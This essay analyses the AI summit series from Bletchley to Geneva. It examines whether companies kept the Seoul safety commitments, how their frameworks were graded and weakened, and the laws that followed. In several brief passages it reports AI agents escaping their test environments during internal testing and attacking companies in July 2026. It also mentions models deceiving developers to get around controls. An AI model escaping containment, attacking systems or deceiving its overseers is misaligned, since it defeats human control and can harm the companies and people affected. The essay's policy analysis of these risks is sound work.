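AISI can already test open models without anyone's permission, but these are four to seven months behind closed models on cyber capabilities. At the rate of progress de Zoete and Burnikell described in their letter to Burnham, an institute that could test only open models would be testing systems that can handle cyber tasks about half as long as those the best models can handle, or shorter.

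## Whether the companies kept the promises made in Seoul

AISI can measure what a model can do, but only the company that built the model can decide to hold it back or stop training it. Governments could therefore continue the Bletchley agenda in their own laboratories without changing anything at the companies that build frontier models. The best evidence of whether the agenda affected those companies comes from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of promises that 16 AI companies made on 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit.

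There were reasons at the time to doubt that the companies would keep their promises. Four developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release, but by late April 2024 three had not yet given AISI that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. When the magazine asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, the British government replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Tech Monitor reported that Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but told reporters that regulation would obviously have to accompany them.

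### What the companies signed

AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the short text of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in full. Each company promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the Paris summit. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company took adequate precautions. It would also explain how the company chose the thresholds, give examples of situations that would cross them, and describe what the company would do if a model came too close to them.

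In their most demanding promise, the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below their thresholds. Ministers made no comparable commitment the next day and only hoped to propose thresholds of their own.

The companies kept a good deal of control. They would set the thresholds themselves, with advice from their home governments "as appropriate", and could withhold commercially sensitive details. They also wrote that their approaches "may evolve" and that they would publish their reasons for any changes. But they agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, which makes the commitments checkable.

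### Who published a framework

The UK government's official page for the commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), added further companies on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, bringing the total to 20. METR, which first proposed such policies, counted 12 published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline. It still counted 12 in December, so the remaining companies were months late.

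| Signatories | Published a framework | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Had a detailed policy before Seoul | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | |
| Other original signatories | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |
| Joined later | Magic, NVIDIA | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM and Samsung partly kept their promises. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, IBM summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. xAI met the deadline with a draft and published a final version in August 2025.

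*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that none of the three Chinese signatories, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, had published a safety framework by November 2025. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had none when the Future of Life Institute collected evidence for its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in June 2026. The institute warns against comparing Chinese and American firms too simply, because Chinese firms answer to binding rules and often follow draft standards before they take effect, which leaves less room for voluntary pledges. Mistral, whose government hosted the Paris summit, had not published a framework by June 2026 either, and it does not have the same excuse.

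Some of the published frameworks omit what the companies had promised to include. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the December edition of its survey, found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine of the 12 frameworks, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies had all three: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere, a Canadian developer, had none. By the end of 2025, fewer than a third of the 20 signatories had put the core of the Seoul pledge in writing.

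### How one threshold rule works

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is among the more detailed. In the version METR and others examined in 2025, the rule for biological and chemical weapons works as follows:

1. OpenAI writes a threat model, an account of how an AI system could lead to severe harm in this field. An internal body called the Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves it.
2. The company sets two thresholds. A model is "High" if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could do using the tools available in 2021. It is "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human help once someone connects it to laboratory equipment.
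3. Testers try to draw out everything the model can do and send the results to the advisory group, along with a report on the planned safeguards.
4. If the model is High, OpenAI must protect it from theft during development and may not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If it is Critical, the company needs safeguards during development too, even if it never plans a release.
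5. The advisory group makes a recommendation and OpenAI's leaders decide. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

If a new model guided chemistry graduates through a synthesis they could not complete with only the tools available in 2021, OpenAI would have to class it as High. It could then release the model only with safeguards such as filters that block requests for such help and monitoring that catches people who get round them. If outside testers broke the filters in an afternoon, OpenAI should delay the release.

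The fixed comparison with 2021 is carefully drafted because it prevents each dangerous product released by a competitor from making the next model look less dangerous. The rest of the rule depends on judgement. OpenAI sets no numerical threshold for "meaningful" help or "sufficiently" low risk, and its leaders can decide without the advisory group and accept whatever risk remains. An outsider could find out whether the company followed these steps but would struggle to show that it made the wrong decision.

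### How independent graders marked the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research organisation SaferAI, compared all 12 frameworks with normal practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. It scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, and gave a firm promise more credit than a phrase like "we may consider".

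Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. G42, an Emirati company, scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which is a reason for some caution about G42's third place.

The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, based on procedures that airlines and power stations have had decades to develop. But a company that copied the best passage on each point from the other frameworks would have scored 54%, three times the median, so most firms could have promised much more by borrowing from each other.

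The companies addressed misuse, one of Bletchley's two concerns, far better than the other, loss of control. The median score for precautions against loss of control was 6%, the lowest for any kind of precaution, and companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Meta and G42 did not cover loss of control in the frameworks METR surveyed.

Stelling and colleagues graded documents, so a company with careful practices but vague documents would have scored too low, and one that ignored its own rules would have scored too high. They found an example of the second problem at xAI, which had promised to share test results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, a public summary of a model and its test results.

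The Future of Life Institute assessed companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. For their safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Mistral, which signed the commitments, and DeepSeek, which did not, both received an F. The institute campaigns for limits on AI development, so low grades are no surprise. The agreement between two studies with different methods is more telling. Both put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top and criticised thresholds as too vague to check.

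The panel also found a gap in when tests took place. In Seoul, companies had agreed to assess risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. The other firms disclosed even less about how outside testing related to internal use. This is a serious weakness because the agents that escaped in July 2026 escaped during internal testing.

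### How the promise to stop weakened

xAI and Google DeepMind both rewrote their frameworks in 2025 while Stelling and colleagues were studying them. xAI's February draft said that the company would have outside teams test its safeguards and would notify law enforcement "immediately" of certain threats. In the August version, both had become things it "may" do. The company also removed specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattacks.

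Google DeepMind made its thresholds less precise. It had defined one as AI that substantially accelerates AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. The new version of its framework omits the figure and the dates. It also allows the company to justify a release on the grounds that the model adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose. But Google DeepMind extended the framework to cover manipulation and models that work against their operators, and Future of Life Institute reviewers gave it credit for this.

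Anthropic's revision attracted the most attention because the company had been the first to publish such a policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced that policy on 24 February 2026, three days after the New Delhi declaration came out.

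The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates recommendations for the whole industry from what Anthropic will do on its own, and it no longer firmly commits the company to pausing alone. It also adds a public safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review of those reports. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The argument is that if a careful developer stops alone, a less careful one takes the lead and the world is no safer. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded that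 all AI companies' safety promises were worthless.

The change was less sudden than it looked, because Anthropic had already reserved the right in the 2025 version to lower its safeguards if a rival without equivalent ones reached the same capabilities first. The Future of Life Institute reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined frameworks "across the board".

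Such exceptions can reinforce each other. Suppose one company releases a risky model without safeguards. A second company reasons that its own similar model adds little danger and releases it without safeguards too. A third can then cite both releases as precedents, so all three could release risky models without safeguards while following their own rules.

These exceptions are hard to reconcile with the Seoul pledge not to develop or deploy, which makes no allowance for competitors. Companies can cite their statement that their approaches might evolve, but changing how to measure a risk is different from deciding to go ahead when the risk is too high. They knew in May 2024 that they had competitors, but they may not have known that governments would abandon their own work on thresholds within nine months, leaving any company that stopped to bear the disadvantage alone.

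Anthropic at least kept the promise to explain itself, publishing its reasons at length. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind.

Companies can still act cautiously after weakening their promises. Less than two months after dropping its pledge, Anthropic chose not to release its Mythos model to the public. But it did so at its own discretion, which the Seoul commitments had been meant to limit. By June, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all said they could support slowing down or pausing if other leading developers, including those in China, did so at the same time and could verify it, but none offered to go first.

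### From promises to law

Legislators have since made parts of the Seoul commitments compulsory. Companies covered by the EU AI Act's rules on systemic risk can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to submit a safety framework to the EU's AI Office. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" such a framework.

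| | Seoul commitments | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the framework | The public | The AI Office | The public |
| Thresholds | Set by the company, and open to checking | Measurable levels of risk based on capabilities, including at least one the model has not reached | Described by the company |
| Reports of serious incidents | No deadline | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
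| Penalty | None | Fines under the AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation |

New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline than California's law, giving developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Both laws give them 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Both also count a loss of control, the second of the dangers identified at Bletchley, as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. An escape like those of July 2026 would not qualify on that ground unless someone was hurt. It might qualify under another clause, which covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

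These duties fill a gap. In Seoul, companies had agreed only to "work toward information sharing", and in 2026 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of an incident.

The EU has the strongest means of enforcement. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined, although the Act still applies to it. Mistral's case shows what law can add, because the company never produced the framework it had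 promised the public but has now agreed to give one to a regulator.

A drawback of the Californian approach is that a developer's lawyers have a reason to keep bold promises out of its framework, because the developer can be fined for breaking them. Anthropic published a separate document for legal compliance in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Two months later it dropped the pledge to pause. SB 53 requires companies to explain how they set thresholds and to follow their own frameworks, but the pledge to stop is the part of the Seoul text they can most easily leave out.

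How much of this legislation comes from Seoul is uncertain and differs between Europe and the United States. For the EU, Velasco and colleagues state that the code of practice built on commitments made at the summits. However, they wrote before the Paris summit, when the code was still a draft, and several of them had an interest in the summits' success. The underlying duty also predates Seoul, since lawmakers passed the Act two months earlier. At most, Seoul influenced how companies would carry out that duty, which is by writing a framework with thresholds.

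The evidence suggests that California and New York drew on the companies' own documents when writing their laws. GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. Seoul prompted some of those frameworks but not the most influential ones, so the summit probably contributed to the American laws indirectly.

### Did Seoul make a difference?

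The same history supports a broader objection, that the companies promised in Seoul what they already meant to do, and that governments merely endorsed rules three of them had written. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) records that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had policies before the summit, and these already covered the broad aims of the commitments in more detail. Even the UK Government announced that developers would publish frameworks "unless they have already done so". METR had proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted it before the Bletchley summit.

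The timing suggests that the promise made in Seoul led companies to publish frameworks. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four companies with a framework in September 2024, four months after Seoul. The fourth was probably Magic, a start-up building coding models, which had not yet signed the Seoul commitments. By the following March there were 12, so eight companies had published their first framework in about six months, on either side of the Paris deadline. Some may also have been preparing for European law, but it is hard to explain why so many would publish then without the Seoul promise.

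The newcomers' frameworks were weaker, averaging about 16% in the SaferAI study, compared with 29% for the three companies that already had a framework. But on 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five leading developers. G42 set up a risk committee and promised annual outside audits, and NVIDIA committed to regular safety drills.

For frontier risk, though, the number of signatories matters less than which of them build the most capable models. Stelling and colleagues count five such developers. Three had frameworks before the summit, and the other two, Meta and xAI, published theirs after it. Meta published a fuller framework in 2026, with provisions on loss of control, and rose from sixth to fourth in the Future of Life Institute's ranking. xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and the reviewers found nothing in its framework that links crossing a threshold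 to a release decision.

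## What moved the agenda, and what a first mover could fix in place

Frontier risk disappeared from the summit declarations in 2025, although AISI kept testing for it, and by late 2026 it was back in Britain's diplomacy. The four views disagree about the cause. It could be the hosts, who each plan their own summit, the United States, home to most of the leading developers, or what AI models turn out to be capable of. Anyone can make these explanations fit the events afterwards, so it helps to ask when the agenda should have changed under each one.

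If the host country sets the summit agenda, the agenda should change at every summit, whoever governs in Washington. If the United States sets it, it should have stayed the same until Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, and changed soon after. If it depends on AI capabilities, governments should return to frontier risk after the incidents and tests of 2026, even in countries that aren't hosting a summit.

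### Checking the explanations against the dates

| Episode | Hosts decide | The United States decides | Capabilities decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley takes up frontier risk, November 2023 | Fits | Partly fits | Partly fits |
| Seoul adds innovation and inclusivity, May 2024 | Fits | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| France gives misuse and loss of control a lower priority, by July 2024 | Fits | Does not fit | Does not fit |
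| Britain renames AISI, February 2025 | Does not fit | Partly fits | Does not fit |
| The United States renames its institute, June 2025 | Does not fit | Fits | Does not fit |
| New Delhi turns to diffusion, February 2026 | Fits | Partly fits | Does not fit |
| Washington makes Anthropic withdraw two models, June 2026 | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
| Switzerland announces its summit theme, August 2026 | Fits | Does not fit | Does not fit |
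| Andy Burnham seeks a global agreement, September 2026 | Partly fits | Does not fit | Fits |

The host countries best explain the changes at the summits themselves. South Korea and France broadened the subject while Joe Biden was president, and Switzerland, the next host, is doing the same. Swiss officials chose the name "Geneva AI Summit" to suggest inclusivity and neutrality, according to ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights*. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust", with two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use.

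The Swiss government published that theme on 14 August 2026, weeks after agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of their test environments. The theme did not mention losing control of AI. Officials said they had left room in the plan for new developments, so the programme may change by next June.

But the hosts' influence cannot explain what governments did between summits. No host made Howard Lutnick rename the American institute or American officials withdraw their support from the scientific report. The change of president explains both decisions, though it came too late to explain what happened at Seoul or the French plans.

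Growing AI capabilities do not easily explain the agenda's shift in 2025, when models became more dangerous but governments lost interest in those dangers. Leaders may respond more to incidents and public warnings than to test results, as Rishi Sunak did in 2023. If so, the agenda also depends on whether people raise the alarm and whether officials listen.

Burnham is the best test available. Before Burnham took office, the journalist Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Burnham's team did not see AI as a priority in itself and wanted to fit it into plans for better public services and for spreading growth beyond London. Manthorpe asked whether this policy would "endure an AI shock". The policy lasted about two months, from 20 July, when Burnham became prime minister, to late September, by which time he wanted global principles for frontier AI, against the declared wishes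 of the American president. Britain's coming G20 presidency gave him an opportunity, but he would have had that opportunity anyway.

An earlier shock had not had this effect. Before Manthorpe wrote, Washington had cut off access to Anthropic's Fable model, causing what he called a "major panic" among thinkers outside the United States. They worried about depending on America, and Burnham's advisers were looking for ways to reduce that dependence. The agents that attacked companies in July raised a different worry, about whether anyone could control such systems, and Burnham's proposals changed accordingly.

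Some episodes fit more than one explanation of what moved the agenda. The American intervention of June 2026 came from the leading AI power and followed the alarm about Mythos. India chose a development agenda for the New Delhi summit, and that agenda also suited a US administration hoping to sell American technology. The Bletchley summit had a British host and American support, and it followed a year of startling progress in chatbots.

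### How a host gains control of the summit

For most regular summits, governments first agree a treaty and create a secretariat, which then organises the meetings, as the UN's climate secretariat does for the annual climate conferences. Velasco and colleagues point out that the AI series began with a meeting and no organisation behind it. It has no fixed members, no agreed way of choosing the next host and no office to track promises.

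The host country's officials pick the summit's name and themes, write the guest list and decide how much say each guest has in the final text. The Seoul hosts largely kept Bletchley's guest list, for example, while France invited far more countries. Velasco and colleagues found that each summit's main focus largely followed the host's national priorities.

Velasco and colleagues published their proposals for reform on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit. They wanted the previous, current and next hosts to plan together as a "troika", an arrangement the G20 already uses. Countries would bid to host, with the role rotating between regions and each host chosen two years ahead. A small permanent team would work across summits.

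The most important change would have been a separate track for advanced AI. A committee of countries with strong AI industries, expertise or regulation would set its agenda under a multi-year plan, and the leading companies could attend as observers. The memo suggests 15 countries and the EU for this committee, including the United States, China, France, India and Britain. The host would keep a second track for public-interest subjects, open to many more countries.

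This might not have saved the Bletchley agenda. Thirteen of those 15 countries signed the Paris Statement, and all 15 later endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which contains nothing specific about frontier models. They might have written something different in a meeting of their own, but a committee that included the United States under Trump would have had trouble agreeing on loss of control in 2025. Under the memo, each host also keeps final authority over what its summit produces.

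Later hosts have adopted some of the easier parts. The Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025) announced two years in advance that the government intended to host. In February 2026 the United Arab Emirates said it would co-chair the Geneva summit and host the next one, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit* (2026). India had likewise co-chaired the Paris summit before hosting its own. Successive hosts therefore overlap, but only in pairs, and they appear to volunteer rather than be chosen by vote.

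No host has created the separate track for advanced AI, though the reformers had contact with at least one host. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), which published the memo, held an official preparatory event in New Delhi four months before India's summit.

The summits still have no secretariat either. The Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) describes a May 2026 workshop where Swiss officials said they were considering how to make the series more permanent without duplicating the UN's work. Participants asked for a public register of summit promises, each with a named owner and a deadline. The Seoul ministers' plan for risk thresholds would have been an early entry, and it would have been marked overdue.

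### Changes of government in Washington and London

Trump revoked Biden's executive order within hours of taking office and signed a replacement three days later. The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) made American leadership the goal and called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025) noted that Trump also told his advisers to identify anything agencies had done under Biden's order that might obstruct the new policy. Trump could cancel the order with a signature, but officials still had to review the work agencies had already begun.

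The Trump administration still supported AI safety in some settings. Brookings points to guidance from April 2025, two months after JD Vance's speech in Paris, that told federal agencies to favour AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient" and to protect civil rights and privacy when they use it. Trump's officials seem to have objected to safety as a reason to restrain American companies, but wanted it in the products the government used.

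Britain's renaming of AISI had a domestic cause, whatever ministers also hoped it would do for relations with Washington. Keir Starmer's Labour government had made economic growth its main aim after winning the July 2024 election. On 13 January 2025 it adopted the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which made 50 recommendations on computing power, data and the use of AI across the economy. That was a week before Trump's inauguration and a month before ministers announced AISI's new name, promising to "unleash growth".

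The two motives are hard to separate because Labour wanted American money for its growth programme. According to Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026), the Tech Prosperity Deal, signed during Trump's state visit, promised £150 billion of future investment in Britain. By July 2026 the deal was reportedly on hold. Yet Britain was willing to annoy Washington on other matters. It kept its tax on digital services, and in June 2026 it banned under-16s from social media, which drew a warning from the American embassy.

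Burnham's focus on growth also explains why AI safety was not his top priority when he took office. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) report in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* that data centres face 15-year waits for a grid connection and that industrial electricity costs three times as much as in America. A prime minister with those problems could easily treat AI as an infrastructure question until an AI risk alarmed him.

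### Why attention passes and some institutions stay

The American political scientist John Kingdon gave an account of such moments in a 1984 book. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise it, he describes three streams of activity: problems that demand attention, policies that specialists have worked out, and politics. Occasionally the streams meet and open a "policy window", a short period in which a government can act. Most windows for major change close before anyone uses them. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that attention often moves on before anyone can design a solution from scratch, so one usually has to be ready in advance.

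In 2023, public warnings had drawn attention to the risks of powerful AI, the idea of testing the most capable models was already circulating, and Sunak wanted an international role for Britain. He used the combination of these three conditions to open an institute. In May 2024, the ministers at Seoul had public attention and political agreement, but no worked-out proposal for thresholds.

Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows* lists several reasons a policy window closes, including that the crisis passes, key people leave, or no single option emerges. By the time leaders met in Paris, the alarm of 2023 had faded, Sunak and Biden were out of office, and nobody had presented the thresholds. When alarm rose again in 2026, Burnham could draw on AISI's existing work to make a proposal within weeks. On this theory, a first mover can't keep a window open, but it can pay people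 to have proposals ready for the next one.

Kingdon developed the theory by studying US federal health and transport policy, as Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* explains. Congress can pass a law while a window is open in Washington, but an international agreement on frontier AI needs windows in Washington and Beijing at about the same time, which is much rarer.

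Research on international norms describes how a practice spreads once a few governments have adopted it. A norm is a shared standard of proper conduct, for example that armies should not use land mines. At first, campaigners and early adopters have to persuade governments one by one. Once around a third of the world's countries have joined, many others tend to follow quickly because they want to look like respectable members of the group. For example, about 60 countries supported a ban on anti-personnel mines by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. Once a norm is widely accepted, people eventually stop debating it.

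Britain wanted a norm that governments should test the most capable models before release, but it never came close to winning the support of a third of the world's countries. Only 28 countries backed the Bletchley Declaration, even though it committed them to much less. More than a third backed the New Delhi text, but that text was about sharing AI's benefits.

Which countries join also matters more than how many. The mine ban spread without the United States because other producers, including Britain and France, gave up their own mines, which reduced the danger even without American participation. But if every country except the United States adopted pre-release testing, most of the leading models could still be released untested.

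### Why early choices become costly to undo

*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) explains why an early choice can last after the reasons for it have gone. Its example is an urn with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The first draw moves the share of red balls from a half to either two thirds or one third. Once the urn holds 50 balls of each colour, the next draw moves the share by only about half a percentage point. The early draws, which are partly luck, therefore largely settle the final mix.

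Pierson takes four causes of this pattern from the economist Brian Arthur, and all four apply to AISI:

- **Set-up costs.** Britain has already paid to recruit specialists and build test facilities, so each further test costs less than it would at a new institute.
- **Learning.** Staff used what they had learned from one simulated network to build harder ones.
- **Coordination.** Evaluators abroad use AISI's testing software, which makes their results easier to compare and the software more worth keeping.
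- **Expectations.** Companies and allied governments plan on the assumption that AISI will be there next year.

The summit's theme has almost none of these advantages. Each new host hires its own team and starts planning afresh, so earlier choices of theme do little to constrain later ones. France lost little by choosing a different subject from South Korea's.

Pierson thinks early choices are especially hard to reverse in politics, partly because laws bind people who disagree with them. But most of what came out of Bletchley was voluntary, so participants can withdraw. He also warns that politicians think short-term. In 1981 Ronald Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, declined to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. A leader hosting a summit this year is similarly tempted to put off dealing with a danger that experts place several years away.

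An arrangement that lasts is not necessarily a good one. Pierson notes that people can get locked into a worse option than one they passed over. Critics who found the Bletchley agenda too narrow could say it was lucky that the summit series remained so easy to change.

### What each part of the agenda would cost to reverse

To apply this reasoning to the products of Bletchley, we need to ask who could undo each one and what they would lose. The losses given below are judgements based on what governments and companies had invested.

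| Product | Who could reverse it | Cost of reversal | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "safety" | Any host, or the minister responsible for an institute | Almost none | It left the summit titles, the New Delhi declaration and the institutes' names; Burnham brought it back in 2026 |
| A forum on frontier risk | The next host | Low, because no rules fix the subject | The meetings continued and grew, but the subject changed |
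| The scientific report | Britain, by ending its support; any other government can only leave | Low for one departing government, higher for Britain | The United States left, and the writers focused more closely on frontier risks |
| The British institute | The British government | High: expert staff, access to models and influence abroad | It lost its work on bias, kept its work on frontier risks and grew |
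| The American institute | The US commerce secretary | Lower, with a budget of about $10 million a year | It kept testing for misuse and took on the promotion of American technology |
| The companies' promises | Each company separately | Some loss of trust, and less if rivals do the same; possible fines where law now requires a framework | Most signatories published frameworks, but leading companies weakened their promises to stop |

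Things that were easier to reverse generally changed more. Burnham's use of "safety" shows that these easy changes can themselves be undone. A new government can revive a word in one speech, but it would need years to rebuild a closed laboratory.

The two institutes are the clearest comparison because they began in the same week with the same purpose. Cavanaugh and Singer say that an industry of over 12,500 people, which checks AI systems for customers and regulators, has grown up around AISI. If ministers closed AISI, they would lose its specialists, who could quickly find jobs elsewhere, and its early-access arrangements, which depend on companies' trust. Lutnick had much less to lose by redirecting the small US institute. But Britain's commitment to the work may also partly explain the difference. Successive British governments spent more on AISI because they cared more about the work,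 and that commitment would have protected it even if closing it had meant losing little.

How much a company loses by breaking a promise depends on what its competitors do, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause alone for this reason. A law changes that because it also binds competitors. The parts of company promises that legislators copied into law are therefore probably the hardest to undo, since lawmakers would have to repeal them in public.

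### What America's lead and Britain's invitations each contributed

Governments would still have done a good deal about frontier AI in 2023 without Bletchley, because the United States, the G7 and the EU were already working on it. Britain's particular contribution was to bring China into a conversation about catastrophic risk, commission the scientific report, and provide a model for the first safety institutes. As co-host of the Seoul summit, it also helped set the deadline that led more companies to publish frameworks.

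This influence depended heavily on sending the invitations, and it faded from the summit texts once Britain no longer did so.

Washington also had a different sort of power because, as Chatham House notes, the frontier models and most of the computing power are in the United States. American support made the Bletchley agenda credible in 2023 because the US government could influence the companies building those models. Losing that support in 2025 did more damage than losing any other signatory would have. In 2026 Washington used its position to restrict foreign access to new models, including AISI's access for a time.

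The United States' power to decide who tested American models did not extend to choosing the summits' subjects, which a host could set for a hundred governments. About 60 countries signed the Paris text that the Americans rejected, and in New Delhi the United States endorsed a declaration that Indian officials had drafted.

AISI gives Britain a little of both kinds of influence. Chatham House credits it with an international standing that "capital cannot buy", but that standing depends partly on early access to models, and Americans can withdraw that access.

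Burnham has chosen to take the Manchester Compact to the G20, where three successive hosts already work together, as Velasco and colleagues wanted for the AI summits. The compact may therefore be less exposed to a change of host than the Bletchley agenda was. When Britain hosts, however, the previous host in that group of three will be the United States.
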